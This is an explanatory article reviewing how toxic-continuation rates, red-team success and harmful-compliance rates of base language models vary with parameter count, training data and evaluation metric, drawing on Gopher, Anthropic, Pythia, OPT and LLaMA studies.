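# How the harmful output rates of base language models change with model size

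## Base models, scale and the different ways to count harmful outputs

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict how a piece of text continues, using a very large body of writing such as web pages, books, news and code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start as base models, then receive further training to answer questions and refuse some requests. Many developers also publish their base models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run one without that extra training. Whether larger base models produce more harmful text depends on how researchers count harmful text and what they mean by size.

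### What next-token training teaches

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, describe the usual set-up in their account of Gopher, a DeepMind model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

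$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

In training, the model reads a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to give the actual next token a higher probability. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens this way. To generate new text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

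This procedure favors truth, helpfulness or good manners only to the extent that the training text has them. For example, Rae and colleagues prompted the base model Gopher with only "What am I thinking?" and sampled three continuations. One is a first-person story about lying awake in bed at 12:37 on a Friday night. Another reads like a blog post, in which the Golden Globes are over and the writer needs to list the films to see in the coming months. The third is more questions, beginning with "Where am I headed?" None of them answers the question, but each is a plausible guess at what might follow it on a web page, and web pages made up more than half of Gopher's training text.

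Other base models fail in similar ways. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the common failures: the model repeats the question, invents further questions, adds background, or answers in a form that no user would want.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's output is a likely continuation of the prompt and that researchers can't treat it as a sincere attempt at the right answer. A textbook, for instance, may print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model may well complete "Answer:" with a wrong option followed by the reason it is wrong. They write about reasoning, but the point also applies to safety. A base model that fails to help with a harmful request hasn't necessarily refused it. It can write a refusal only where one is a likely continuation,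 which may happen more often if the training data includes chatbot transcripts.

### What tuning adds, and what "untuned" leaves out

Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. Chan and colleagues explain that each example pairs an instruction with a good response, separated by special markers, and that only the response tokens are used to adjust the model's weights. The model learns that a successful answer always follows the marker. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, to make the model more likely to produce the preferred kind.

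In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's outputs, their choices become a reward signal, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn a high reward. OpenAI applied RLHF to its base model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that RLHF is meant to close the gap between GPT-3's training objective, predicting the next token on a web page, and the objective of following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3, so tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its size.

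"Untuned", then, should mean that a model has had no instruction tuning, preference tuning or reinforcement learning. An untuned model may still have seen instructions during base training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a recent open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its base training has a middle stage of 100 billion tokens, in which the developers deliberately included instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for later tuning. Gopher's stray continuations from 2021 are probably a poor guide to how such a base model treats a question. Some models skip instruction tuning but still aren't base models. For example, *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a version of Olmo 3 that went straight from base training to reinforcement learning.

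The word "base" needs checking in every study, because some researchers use it for whatever model they started from. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) calls Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned chat model, an "untuned base model". *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang et al., 2026) uses "Base" in its safety test results for a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on instructions. A reader who relied on the tables alone would mistake both for base models.

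To hold a conversation with a base model, a tester has to give it some text that looks like a conversation. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) used a single short example dialogue and called the result a plain language model, because it stays as close as possible to the base model and has no safety measure. Their prompted model got fourteen examples of an assistant being helpful, honest and harmless. The parameters can be identical in both cases, so a base model's harm rate depends on the text placed before the question.

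### Parameters, tokens and compute

People call a model big for different reasons. They may mean its number of parameters, the number of tokens it trained on, or its compute, which is the amount of arithmetic that training took. A standard approximation ties the quantities together:

$$C\approx 6ND$$

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute, measured in arithmetic operations, between parameters and training tokens. They trained a model called Chinchilla to test their conclusion, and it did better than Gopher on a large range of tests. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla used a similar amount of compute, about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, but has a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and was trained on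 more than four times as many tokens (1.4 trillion). A finding that "bigger models are more harmful" could therefore imply that Gopher is the more harmful of the two if "bigger" refers to parameters, as it usually does in studies of harmful output, or that Chinchilla is if it refers to tokens.

The effect of size is best studied within a model family, a set of models that differ in number of parameters but share their data and training recipe. If a researcher compares a small model from one company with a large one from another, the training text, the filtering and the number of tokens also differ, and any of them could explain a difference in harmful output rates.

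Pythia is among the most tightly controlled model families. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each on the same roughly 300 billion tokens of text in the same order. Even in this family, the size comparison depends on which parameters are counted. Most of the smallest model's parameters are in the tables that translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers, and Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding these for most analyses. The largest model has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest in total, or about 600 times as many when the tables are excluded. Because every Pythia model saw the same number of tokens, compute also rises in step with parameters. Under the formula above, it is impossible to change N while holding both C and D fixed.

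Many model families vary the amount of training data along with model size. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Google trained its open Gemma 3 models on 2 trillion tokens at 1 billion parameters, 4 trillion at 4 billion, 12 trillion at 12 billion and 14 trillion at 27 billion. If the largest model produced harmful outputs more often than the smallest, the cause might be its 27 times as many parameters or its seven times as much training text, and researchers couldn't tell which from the harm rates alone. Other families lack published base models at sizes researchers would most like to test. Ettinger and colleagues note that there is none for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

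### Four rates that share a name

Unprompted toxicity is how often a model writes toxic text without a prompt. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five models only a marker for the start of a text and collected 10,000 short samples from each. They scored the samples with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and used a score of 0.5 as the threshold for toxic text. If a model wrote nine cake recipes and one comment calling a referee an idiot, its unprompted toxicity would be one in ten.

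To measure toxicity after a prompt, researchers give a model an opening to continue. Gehman and colleagues split 100,000 sentences from the web in half and had each model continue each first half 25 times. If the opening contains an insult, another insult is a good prediction of what comes next. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a 0.33 chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 tries with no opening, 0.48 after a non-toxic opening and 0.88 after a toxic one.

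GPT-2's figure of 0.33 is the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 samples. If the samples are independent, that is about 1.6% per sample, so reading 0.33 as the share of GPT-2's text that is toxic would overstate that share about twentyfold. Rae and colleagues also use "unprompted" in two senses, first for text generated from nothing and later for Gopher without its dialogue instructions but still given a toxic opening. Confusing the two would undermine any conclusion about size, because in the Gopher family only toxicity after a prompt rose with model size.

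Red-team success measures how a model behaves when someone is trying to make it produce harmful output. Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a model and get it to behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). A second measure was the score from a model trained on such choices to rate how harmless a response is. The researchers left the definition of "harmful" to the workers. For example, a tester might spend four turns trying to get a model to insult her cooking, get an insult about her soup, and rate the attempt 3.

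Many later studies instead report an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define this as the fraction of attacks "judged successful". They argue that rates from two studies often can't be meaningfully compared, because the studies differ in which attacks they ran, who or what judged them, and whether one success in many tries was enough to count an attack as successful.

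Harmful compliance is a narrower measure, the share of harmful requests that get an understandable, on-topic answer containing the harmful help. Bell and colleagues wrote a clear rubric for it and gave it to Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. An answer counts even if it is partial or opens with a warning, as long as it is useful for the harmful purpose. Vague remarks that nobody could act on do not count. The judge scores rudeness separately, so an answer's tone does not affect whether it counts as compliance. For example, if a student asks a model for an essay to hand in as their own work, a polite, well-organised essay is compliance. A reply that calls the student lazy and tells them to write it themselves is a refusal, though a toxicity classifier would presumably flag that reply and pass the essay. A reply that only offers three more essay titles is neither.

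That last outcome, the miss, is rare enough in a good chatbot that researchers can ignore it, but it may make up most of a base model's responses. Lemofouet and colleagues found a similar problem in a chat model. They gave Qwen 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language, and had a judge mark each response safe or unsafe. The judge marked all 500 safe, which the study recorded as a perfect refusal rate. But the judge also rated 96.2% of these "refusals" as poor Hausa, and when the researchers read some of them, they found that the model frequently hadn't engaged with the prompt. Because the model was tuned and its weakness was in Hausa, the result isn't direct evidence about small base models. It does show that a refusal rate is hard to interpret unless the study counts misses separately.

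### One model, four results

An invented base model with 1 billion parameters shows how far the rates can drift apart.

| Test of the invented model | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 texts that start from nothing | 10 toxic | 1% |
| 1,000 continuations of rude openings | 300 toxic | 30% |
| 50 conversations with red-teamers | 20 successful | 40% |
| 100 requests for harmful help | 4 comply, 1 refuses, 95 miss | 4% |

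The rates in the table are compatible because they come from different tests. Most text on the web is civil, so most text the model generates without a prompt is civil too. A rude opening makes a rude continuation likely. Red-teamers have several turns each and count any offensive output as a success, which is much easier to get from a weak model than usable instructions. To give harmful help, the model has to stay on the subject and know something about it, and it usually does neither. A developer who looked only at the 1% and 4% rates would conclude that this model is safe.

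The 4% compliance rate is the most worrying figure because the model refused only one request. Suppose a larger model from the same family also refuses one request in a hundred but misses the point of 40, where the small one missed the point of 95. Its compliance rate is 59%. Small base models do often look safe when someone asks them for harmful help. Wang and colleagues, who tested base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, dispute what they describe as a prevalent belief that poor instruction-following protects base models from misuse. If small models are protected, but only because they miss the point of requests, larger base models may lose that protection as they get better at staying on the subject.

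## Toxic continuations and model size within one model family

As base models get better at staying on the subject, they also get better at matching a text's tone. If the text is rude, a larger model will usually continue it more rudely than a smaller one from the same family. Researchers have found this pattern in three families: DeepMind's Gopher, an early Anthropic family, and Pythia. In Gopher and Pythia, the increase mostly stops at a few billion parameters. Without a prompt, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model is no more toxic than the 44-million-parameter one.

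### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Most of this evidence comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 half-sentences that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They used Perspective API to score sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, from 0–0.25 up to 0.75–1, rather than sampling at random. They cut each sentence in half, scored the halves separately and kept the first half as the opening, which averages about 12 tokens. About 22,000 openings score 0.5 or more and count as toxic, while about 77,000 score lower and count as non-toxic.

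To test a model, a program has it write 25 separate continuations of the same opening, each up to 20 tokens long. The program picks tokens by nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Perspective API then scores the continuations.

Because the sentences were chosen this way, more than a third of the "non-toxic" openings must come from sentences that turn toxic later. Half of the full sentences are toxic, but only about a fifth of the openings are. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 openings that drew at least one extremely toxic continuation (0.9 or higher) from each of their five untuned models. Many of these openings were toxic themselves. The non-toxic ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". An insult is a reasonable guess at what follows "full of", so a model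 that predicts text well will often produce one.

### Average toxicity and the chance of at least one toxic text

Researchers turn these scores into a single figure for each model in several ways, and the choice can decide whether size seems to matter. Let $P$ be the set of openings, $K$ the number of continuations per opening, and $t_{p,i}$ the toxicity score of continuation $i$ of opening $p$. Average toxicity is the mean of all the scores:

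$$\text{average toxicity}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}t_{p,i}$$

Gehman and colleagues reported two other metrics. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the $K$ scores for each opening, averaged over all openings. Toxicity probability is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

Toxicity probability depends heavily on $K$. Suppose that each continuation of some opening has the same chance $r$ of being toxic, independently of the others. The chance of at least one toxic text in $K$ tries is then

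$$1-(1-r)^K$$

With $K=25$, the probability of at least one toxic continuation is about 40% if the rate per sample is 2%, and about 64% if it is 4%. Doubling the rate from 20% to 40% only raises the probability from 99.6% to almost exactly 100%. A model could therefore produce toxic text twice as often after rude openings with almost no change in this probability.

Estimating the rate per sample from the figure is also risky, because openings differ in how often they lead to toxic text. If half of the openings have a rate of 4% and the other half have a rate of zero, the average rate is 2%. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 tries, averaged over the openings, is then 32%, but it would be 40% if every opening had a rate of 2%. Real data may show the same effect. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations scored above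 0.5. If that rate were the same for every opening, 66% of openings would lead to at least one toxic text in 25 tries. Gehman and colleagues measured 48% for GPT-2 after non-toxic openings. Differences between the two set-ups could explain some of the gap, and so could a minority of openings that lead to most of the toxic text.

Some researchers use the term "toxicity probability" for different figures. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the average score across outputs, as a percentage. If every output of a model scored 0.3, its toxicity probability would be 30% by that description and zero by Gehman and colleagues' definition.

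### Gopher: more toxic after toxic openings only

DeepMind trained all six models in the Gopher family on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text. Rae and colleagues gave each model a tenth of the RealToxicityPrompts openings and had it write 25 continuations of each, up to 100 tokens long, for a total of about 250,000 continuations per model. They sorted the openings by toxicity and compared the continuations' average toxicity scores.

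Every model wrote more toxic text after more toxic openings, and the toxicity of the larger models' text followed that of the opening more closely. After toxic openings, average toxicity rose with size and levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters. The only evidence for the levelling off is that the 280 billion parameter model was about as toxic as the 7.1 billion one, since the family has no sizes in between. Continuations were nearly always less toxic than their openings, even for the largest model.

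Rae and colleagues also had each model generate 25,000 texts without an opening. Average toxicity was 0.079 for the smallest model and 0.075 for the largest. The table gives the share of these texts that scored above 0.5, next to the toxicity probabilities for the two kinds of opening.

| Gopher model | No opening: share of texts that are toxic | Non-toxic opening: at least one toxic text in 25 | Toxic opening: at least one toxic text in 25 |
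|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 0.6% | 37% | 85% |
| 117 million | 0.6% | 41% | 88% |
| 417 million | 0.6% | 44% | 90% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.5% | 44% | 91% |
| 7.1 billion | 0.4% | 36% | 87% |
| 280 billion | 0.4% | 38% | 89% |

When the models generated text without a prompt, toxic outputs were rare at every size and became slightly rarer as the models grew, so size alone evidently doesn't make a model more likely to produce toxic text. Toxic outputs were also rarer than in the training text, where 0.8% of samples had a toxicity score above 0.5.

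The last column shows no clear trend, although average toxicity after toxic openings did rise with size. Size appears to make no difference if we look only at the toxicity probabilities. Saturation probably explains part of this, since even the smallest model produced at least one toxic text for 85% of toxic openings. It can't explain the column for non-toxic openings, where the figures had plenty of room to rise, and the evidence for an effect of size is weak there.

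The toxicity of the opening matters far more than the size of the model in this table. A toxic opening adds at least 46 percentage points over a non-toxic one at every size, while the largest difference between any two sizes is 8 points. Training data matters about as much as size. Rae and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of filtered web text. Its figures were 37% for non-toxic openings and 87% for toxic ones, compared with 44% and 91% for the Gopher model of the same size.

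When Rae and colleagues later write that toxicity increases with scale "in the unprompted setting", they mean Gopher without its dialogue instructions, not the text it generated with no input.

### Anthropic's models: a steady rise in the average

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, ran a similar test at Anthropic on seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. They used 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. An open-source classifier scored the continuations. On these openings, its scores correlated strongly with those of Perspective API (0.83, where the maximum is 1).

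The plain models, which got only the opening, became more toxic on average at every step up in size. This happened after non-toxic openings as well as toxic ones, and the increase continued up to 52 billion parameters. (When the researchers put examples of a polite assistant in front of the opening, the trend changed, as a later section explains.)

Toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity rose less smoothly. To find out why, Askell and colleagues looked at the full spread of scores. Most scores clustered near the bottom of the scale, a smaller group clustered near the top, and few fell in between. As the models grew, texts gradually moved from the low cluster to the high one.

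Average toxicity is the better measure for a question about model size, as an invented example shows. Suppose a polite text scores 0.05 for toxicity and a rude one scores 0.95. If a small model is rude 20% of the time and a large one 25% of the time, average toxicity rises by about a fifth, from 0.23 to 0.275. The chance of at least one rude text in 25 rises only from 99.6% to 99.9%, which a researcher could easily attribute to noise. A developer whose product shows thousands of people one text each would also care more about the average than about the worst of 25.

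Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, published a further analysis of Anthropic's models some months before the red-teaming study described in the previous section. They again took 1,000 openings, half of them toxic, and 25 continuations of each. They then fitted a linear regression, a formula that predicts the score of each continuation from the size of the model and the kind of opening:

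$$\text{toxicity}=\beta_{\text{size}}+\gamma\cdot\text{toxic opening}+\text{error}$$

Here "toxic opening" is 1 if the opening is toxic and 0 otherwise, and each model size has its own coefficient $\beta$. These coefficients rose smoothly with size, by more than chance would explain. The Gopher results suggest that size matters more after a toxic opening, but this formula can't test that because each coefficient averages over both kinds of opening.

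Ganguli and colleagues caution that they don't know how a given difference in score affects people who read the texts, and that different readers may react differently to texts with the same score. A statistically significant difference can still be too small for a reader to notice. The regression doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because it uses the same models and takes its openings from the same source, so the two papers together are evidence from one model family.

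OpenAI's GPT-3 family covers a similar range of sizes. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, trained GPT-3 models further on a small set of texts written to reflect chosen values. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior* gives the sizes as 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The base models consistently scored as more toxic than the values-targeted ones. Toxicity fell less in control models trained on writing of similar quality that didn't target those values. This is good evidence about tuning, but it adds little on whether a large untuned GPT-3 is more toxic than a small one, because the comparison is between tuned and untuned models.

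### Pythia: the cleanest test

The best-controlled experiment uses Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built a set of 425,000 openings in 17 languages. They halved whole documents rather than sentences, so their openings average about 400 tokens, compared with 12 in RealToxicityPrompts, and give a model far more text from which to pick up the tone.

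The Pythia test used 5,000 English openings spread across the toxicity scale and sampled ten continuations of up to 512 tokens for each opening. Perspective API scored the continuations.

| Pythia model | Average toxicity | At least one toxic text in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.210 | 37.5% |
| 160 million | 0.249 | 43.0% |
| 410 million | 0.295 | 46.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.312 | 48.7% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.318 | 48.5% |
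| 2.8 billion | 0.323 | 48.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.328 | 49.7% |
| 12 billion | 0.328 | 49.3% |

Average toxicity rose by more than half between the smallest and largest models. Over 70% of that increase occurred between 70 million and 410 million parameters. About 4% occurred between 2.8 billion and 12 billion, even though model size grew more than fourfold over that range.

Jain and colleagues measured these differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Models with at least 1 billion parameters differed from the smallest model by 0.3 or more, while the models with 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters differed by at most 0.1. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the gap between the smallest and largest models is about 0.5. This is a medium effect, but the two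 models' scores still overlap a great deal, so many of the small model's continuations are more toxic than many of the large model's.

According to Gehman and colleagues, Perspective API's developers calibrated its scores so that they can be read as probabilities. The increase in the average score from 0.210 to 0.328 would then mean that the share of toxic texts rises from about one in five to about one in three. This assumes that the calibration holds for model-written text, which isn't certain. When Gehman and colleagues checked the classifier against their own judgments, they agreed with it on 88% of 100 human-written documents but only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. If the classifier makes different mistakes on the clumsy prose of a very small model, those mistakes could account for part of the curve.

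In this experiment, toxicity probability rises along with the average, which it didn't do for Gopher. The prompts cover the whole toxicity scale and each has only ten continuations, so the probability is far below its maximum.

Differences in training data can't explain why toxicity rises with size in Pythia, but memorisation might contribute. Jain and colleagues took many of their English openings from the Pile, the public collection of text used to train the Pythia models, so some models may have been trained on the documents they had to continue. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so a large Pythia model might sometimes reproduce the toxic second half of a document. This probably isn't the main cause, because average toxicity after toxic openings also rose with size in the Gopher family, where the openings came from another source and were much too short to identify most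 documents. Repeating the test with openings written after the models were trained would show whether memorisation contributes.

### Do larger models simply match the tone better?

Rae and colleagues suggest that more parameters make a model better able to respond "like-for-like". Toxic text tends to follow toxic text, and on this view a larger model is better at predicting how a particular text continues but has no greater tendency to be toxic.

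A simplified formula shows what this explanation predicts. Let $b$ be the share of all web text that is toxic, and let $q$ be the share of real continuations that are toxic after a given kind of opening. Let $\lambda$ stand for how well a model uses the tone of the opening, from 0 (it ignores the tone) to 1 (it uses the tone perfectly). The model's rate of toxic continuations is then

$$m=(1-\lambda)\,b+\lambda\,q$$

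Suppose 1% of web text is toxic, but people who begin with an insult follow it with more toxic text 40% of the time. A small model with $\lambda=0.25$ then writes a toxic continuation after about 11% of insulting openings, and a larger one with $\lambda=0.9$ after about 36%.

The formula predicts a plateau because $\lambda$ can't exceed 1. Once a model has learned how often rude writers stay rude, extra parameters may improve its facts or reasoning, but they can't push the rate past 40%.

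It also predicts that toxicity stays flat across model sizes when the model is given no opening. The model then has no tone to match and has to begin the text itself. If it begins rude and polite texts in about the same proportions as on the web, the values of $q$ average out to $b$, and the overall rate is 1% whatever $\lambda$ is. A large model then writes its few rude texts more consistently, but it doesn't write more of them. This fits the Gopher results well.

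Samples in the Gopher paper show small models failing to match the toxicity of a prompt. Rae and colleagues gave all six models the same opening, an attack on a politician with a toxicity score of 0.86. The 44-million-parameter model drifted into a muddled passage about the police and other public figures, which scored 0.10. The 117-million model wrote something like a short biography (0.12). The 417-million model added two more insults and then moved on to health care (0.30). The 1.4-billion model kept up the name-calling for longer (0.59), and the 280-billion model wrote a fluent attack throughout. One set of samples proves little, and the 7.1-billion model scored only 0.45, but the small models' low scores here clearly come from straying from the prompt.

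Correlations between the toxicity of openings and continuations are consistent with this explanation. Across the models in their study, Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for instruction-tuned models and 0.49 for preference-tuned models. For the Pythia family as a whole, it was 0.71. Base models follow the tone of their openings closely, and tuning weakens the link. Calculating the correlation separately for each Pythia size would test the explanation more directly. If the explanation is right, the correlation should rise steadily from 70 million parameters to about 2.8 billion and change little after that.

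Jain and colleagues instead describe toxicity as a "long-tail phenomenon", rare in the training text and captured only by models above about 1 billion parameters. In its simplest form, this account doesn't fit the Gopher data. If small models hadn't learned to write toxic text, they would write less of it without a prompt, but the 44-million-parameter model did so slightly more often than the 280-billion-parameter one. Small models seem instead not to have learned when toxic text is likely. If the long-tail account is revised in this way, it is close to the tone-matching one.

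Larger models are also better at recognising toxic text. Rae and colleagues showed the Gopher models up to 20 example comments, each labelled toxic or not, and asked them to label new ones. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The smaller models did about as well as random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, or worse. The 280-billion-parameter model reached about 0.76, still far below specialised classifiers such as Perspective API, at 0.97.

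Better recognition of toxicity may not explain why larger models match a toxic tone, because the two abilities improve at different sizes. Toxicity after toxic openings had levelled off by 7.1 billion parameters, while the largest model was much better than the others at labelling comments. A model apparently doesn't need to be able to label a comment as toxic to continue it in the same tone. Small models may also fail the labelling test because they can't learn a task from a few examples, regardless of what they have learned about toxicity.

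Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that their plain models became more toxic with size even after non-toxic openings. This is the hardest result to reconcile with tone matching, because larger models that follow the opening more closely should become more polite after polite openings. The way Gehman and colleagues chose their sentences may explain the result. More than a third of the non-toxic openings come from sentences that later turned toxic, and a better predictor would predict more of those toxic endings. This explanation is easy to check because RealToxicityPrompts includes a toxicity score for the second half of every sentence. If it is right, the increase should be concentrated in openings whose original second half was toxic, and the other non-toxic openings should show no increase, or even a fall.

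The size at which toxicity levels off also varies between families. The plateau starts near 2.8 billion parameters for Pythia and by 7.1 billion for Gopher, while toxicity in Anthropic's models was still rising at 52 billion. The length of the openings may explain part of the difference. Even a fairly small model can pick up the tone from four hundred tokens of abuse, but half a sentence leaves more to infer, and a larger model may be better at that. Length doesn't explain why toxicity levelled off in Gopher but not in Anthropic's models, since both were given short openings. The studies used different classifiers, and Anthropic's continuations were at most 20 tokens long while Gopher's were up to 100, so the curves aren't directly comparable.

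All of these models also date from 2023 or earlier. Newer families such as Olmo 3 include instruction data in base training, so their models see many examples of helpful replies. If tone matching is the right explanation, such a model should still continue a rude blog post rudely. But it might respond quite differently to a rude question, because questions in its training text are more often followed by polite answers.

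## Why comparisons between model families disagree

Jain and colleagues found that toxicity rose with model size in Pythia, but the trend almost vanished when they pooled base models from many families. Across those models, the correlation between the number of parameters and the toxicity of a continuation was 0.015, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters had the highest average toxicity in the study, although the study included models ten times that size.

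Some of the disagreement comes from how correlations are calculated. Jain and colleagues report a correlation of 0.015 that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is possible only if they calculated it over tens of thousands of individual continuations rather than a few dozen models. Continuations vary widely even within one model, which may write politely after one opening and rudely after another. Judging from the published averages and spreads, the same calculation within Pythia would give only about 0.1, even though the trend there is clear. A tiny correlation across continuations can therefore occur even when there is a real difference between models. But 0.015 is far below 0.1, and differences in training data probably account for much of the gap.

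### How training data can hide a trend

Suppose one developer trains its models on forum posts and another trains larger models on edited news.

| Invented model | Training text | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|
| A, 1 billion | Forum posts | 30% |
| A, 10 billion | Forum posts | 36% |
| B, 10 billion | Edited news | 24% |
| B, 100 billion | Edited news | 30% |

In both families, a model with ten times the parameters has a toxicity rate 6 percentage points higher. But the family with larger models was trained on cleaner data, which cancels the effect of size when the families are combined. The average rate is 30% at every size, so the correlation between size and toxicity across the four models is zero.

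To see this in general, write the toxicity of a model with $N$ parameters from family $f$ as $\alpha_f+\beta\log_{10}N$, where $\alpha_f$ depends on the family's data and $\beta$ is the effect of a tenfold increase in size. A line fitted to all the models at once then has the slope

$$\beta+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\alpha_f,\log_{10}N)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log_{10}N)}$$

The second term is zero only if the families with more toxic data are neither larger nor smaller than the rest. In the example it is −6, which cancels the true effect of +6. If the larger models had the more toxic data, it would make the effect of size look larger than it is.

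Chetnani's 2023 master's thesis, *Evaluating the Impact of Model Size on Toxicity and Stereotyping*, compares Meta's OPT models with a series from the research group EleutherAI (GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX). Each model continued the same 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts once, and Perspective API scored the continuations.

| Size | Toxic texts per 1,000, EleutherAI | Toxic texts per 1,000, OPT |
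|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 45 | 94 |
| 1.3 billion | 75 | 107 |
| 6 or 6.7 billion | 85 | 125 |
| 20 or 30 billion | 80 | 107 |

Within both the OPT and EleutherAI series, toxicity mostly rises with size up to about 6 billion parameters, though Chetnani found no statistically significant differences among models of 1.3 billion parameters or more. But at 125 million parameters, the OPT model wrote toxic text twice as often as the EleutherAI model. Comparing only the smallest OPT model with the largest EleutherAI model could therefore suggest that toxicity falls slightly with size, because the OPT model wrote 94 toxic texts and the EleutherAI model, which is 160 times larger, wrote 80.

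In its developers' tests, OPT-175B, the largest OPT model, was more toxic than both OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci, which has the same number of parameters, and PaLM, a Google family of models with up to 540 billion parameters. The developers suspect the cause is the unmoderated social-media text in OPT-175B's training data, which would make a model more familiar with toxic language and so more likely both to write it and to recognise it. OPT-175B did detect hate speech better than Davinci, as this explanation predicts. However, the developers used Davinci through OpenAI's commercial service, which they thought might have had its own safety controls, so the difference in toxicity between OPT-175B and Davinci may not come only from the models themselves.

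Better evidence comes from the Gopher paper, where Rae and colleagues scored three models of nearly equal size with the same method. They had trained two of them, one on Gopher's training text and one on C4, the filtered web collection. The third was OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When the models generated text without a prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 12% for the C4 model, 19% for the Gopher model and 42% for GPT-2. Across the six Gopher sizes, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, the chance ranged only from 13% to 20%. GPT-2 may differ from the other two in more than its data, but Rae and colleagues conclude that training text probably matters more than scale.

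### Published results by size

Meta's first LLaMA family is often cited as evidence that larger models are more toxic. In *LLaMA* (2023), Meta had each model continue all 100,000 openings in RealToxicityPrompts, then repeated the test with a request to complete the sentence in a "polite, respectful, and unbiased manner". When Meta released Llama 2, it also ran the first LLaMA models on ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about different social groups.

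| LLaMA model | RealToxicityPrompts, average score | With the request for politeness | ToxiGen, share of toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.106 | 0.081 | 23.0% |
| 13 billion | 0.104 | 0.095 | 23.1% |
| 33 billion | 0.107 | 0.087 | 22.6% |
| 65 billion | 0.128 | 0.141 | 21.8% |

On RealToxicityPrompts, nearly all of the increase in toxicity occurs between the two largest models, which have 33 and 65 billion parameters. On ToxiGen, the 65-billion-parameter model is the least toxic of the four models. Both results are for the same models with the same training data, so the disagreement here comes from the difference between the tests.

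The request for politeness lowered the smallest model's score and raised the largest one's. This doesn't fit well with the idea that larger models simply match the tone of a text better, because the request is itself polite. The half-sentence after the request may well influence the continuation more, but that wouldn't explain why the request raised the largest model's score.

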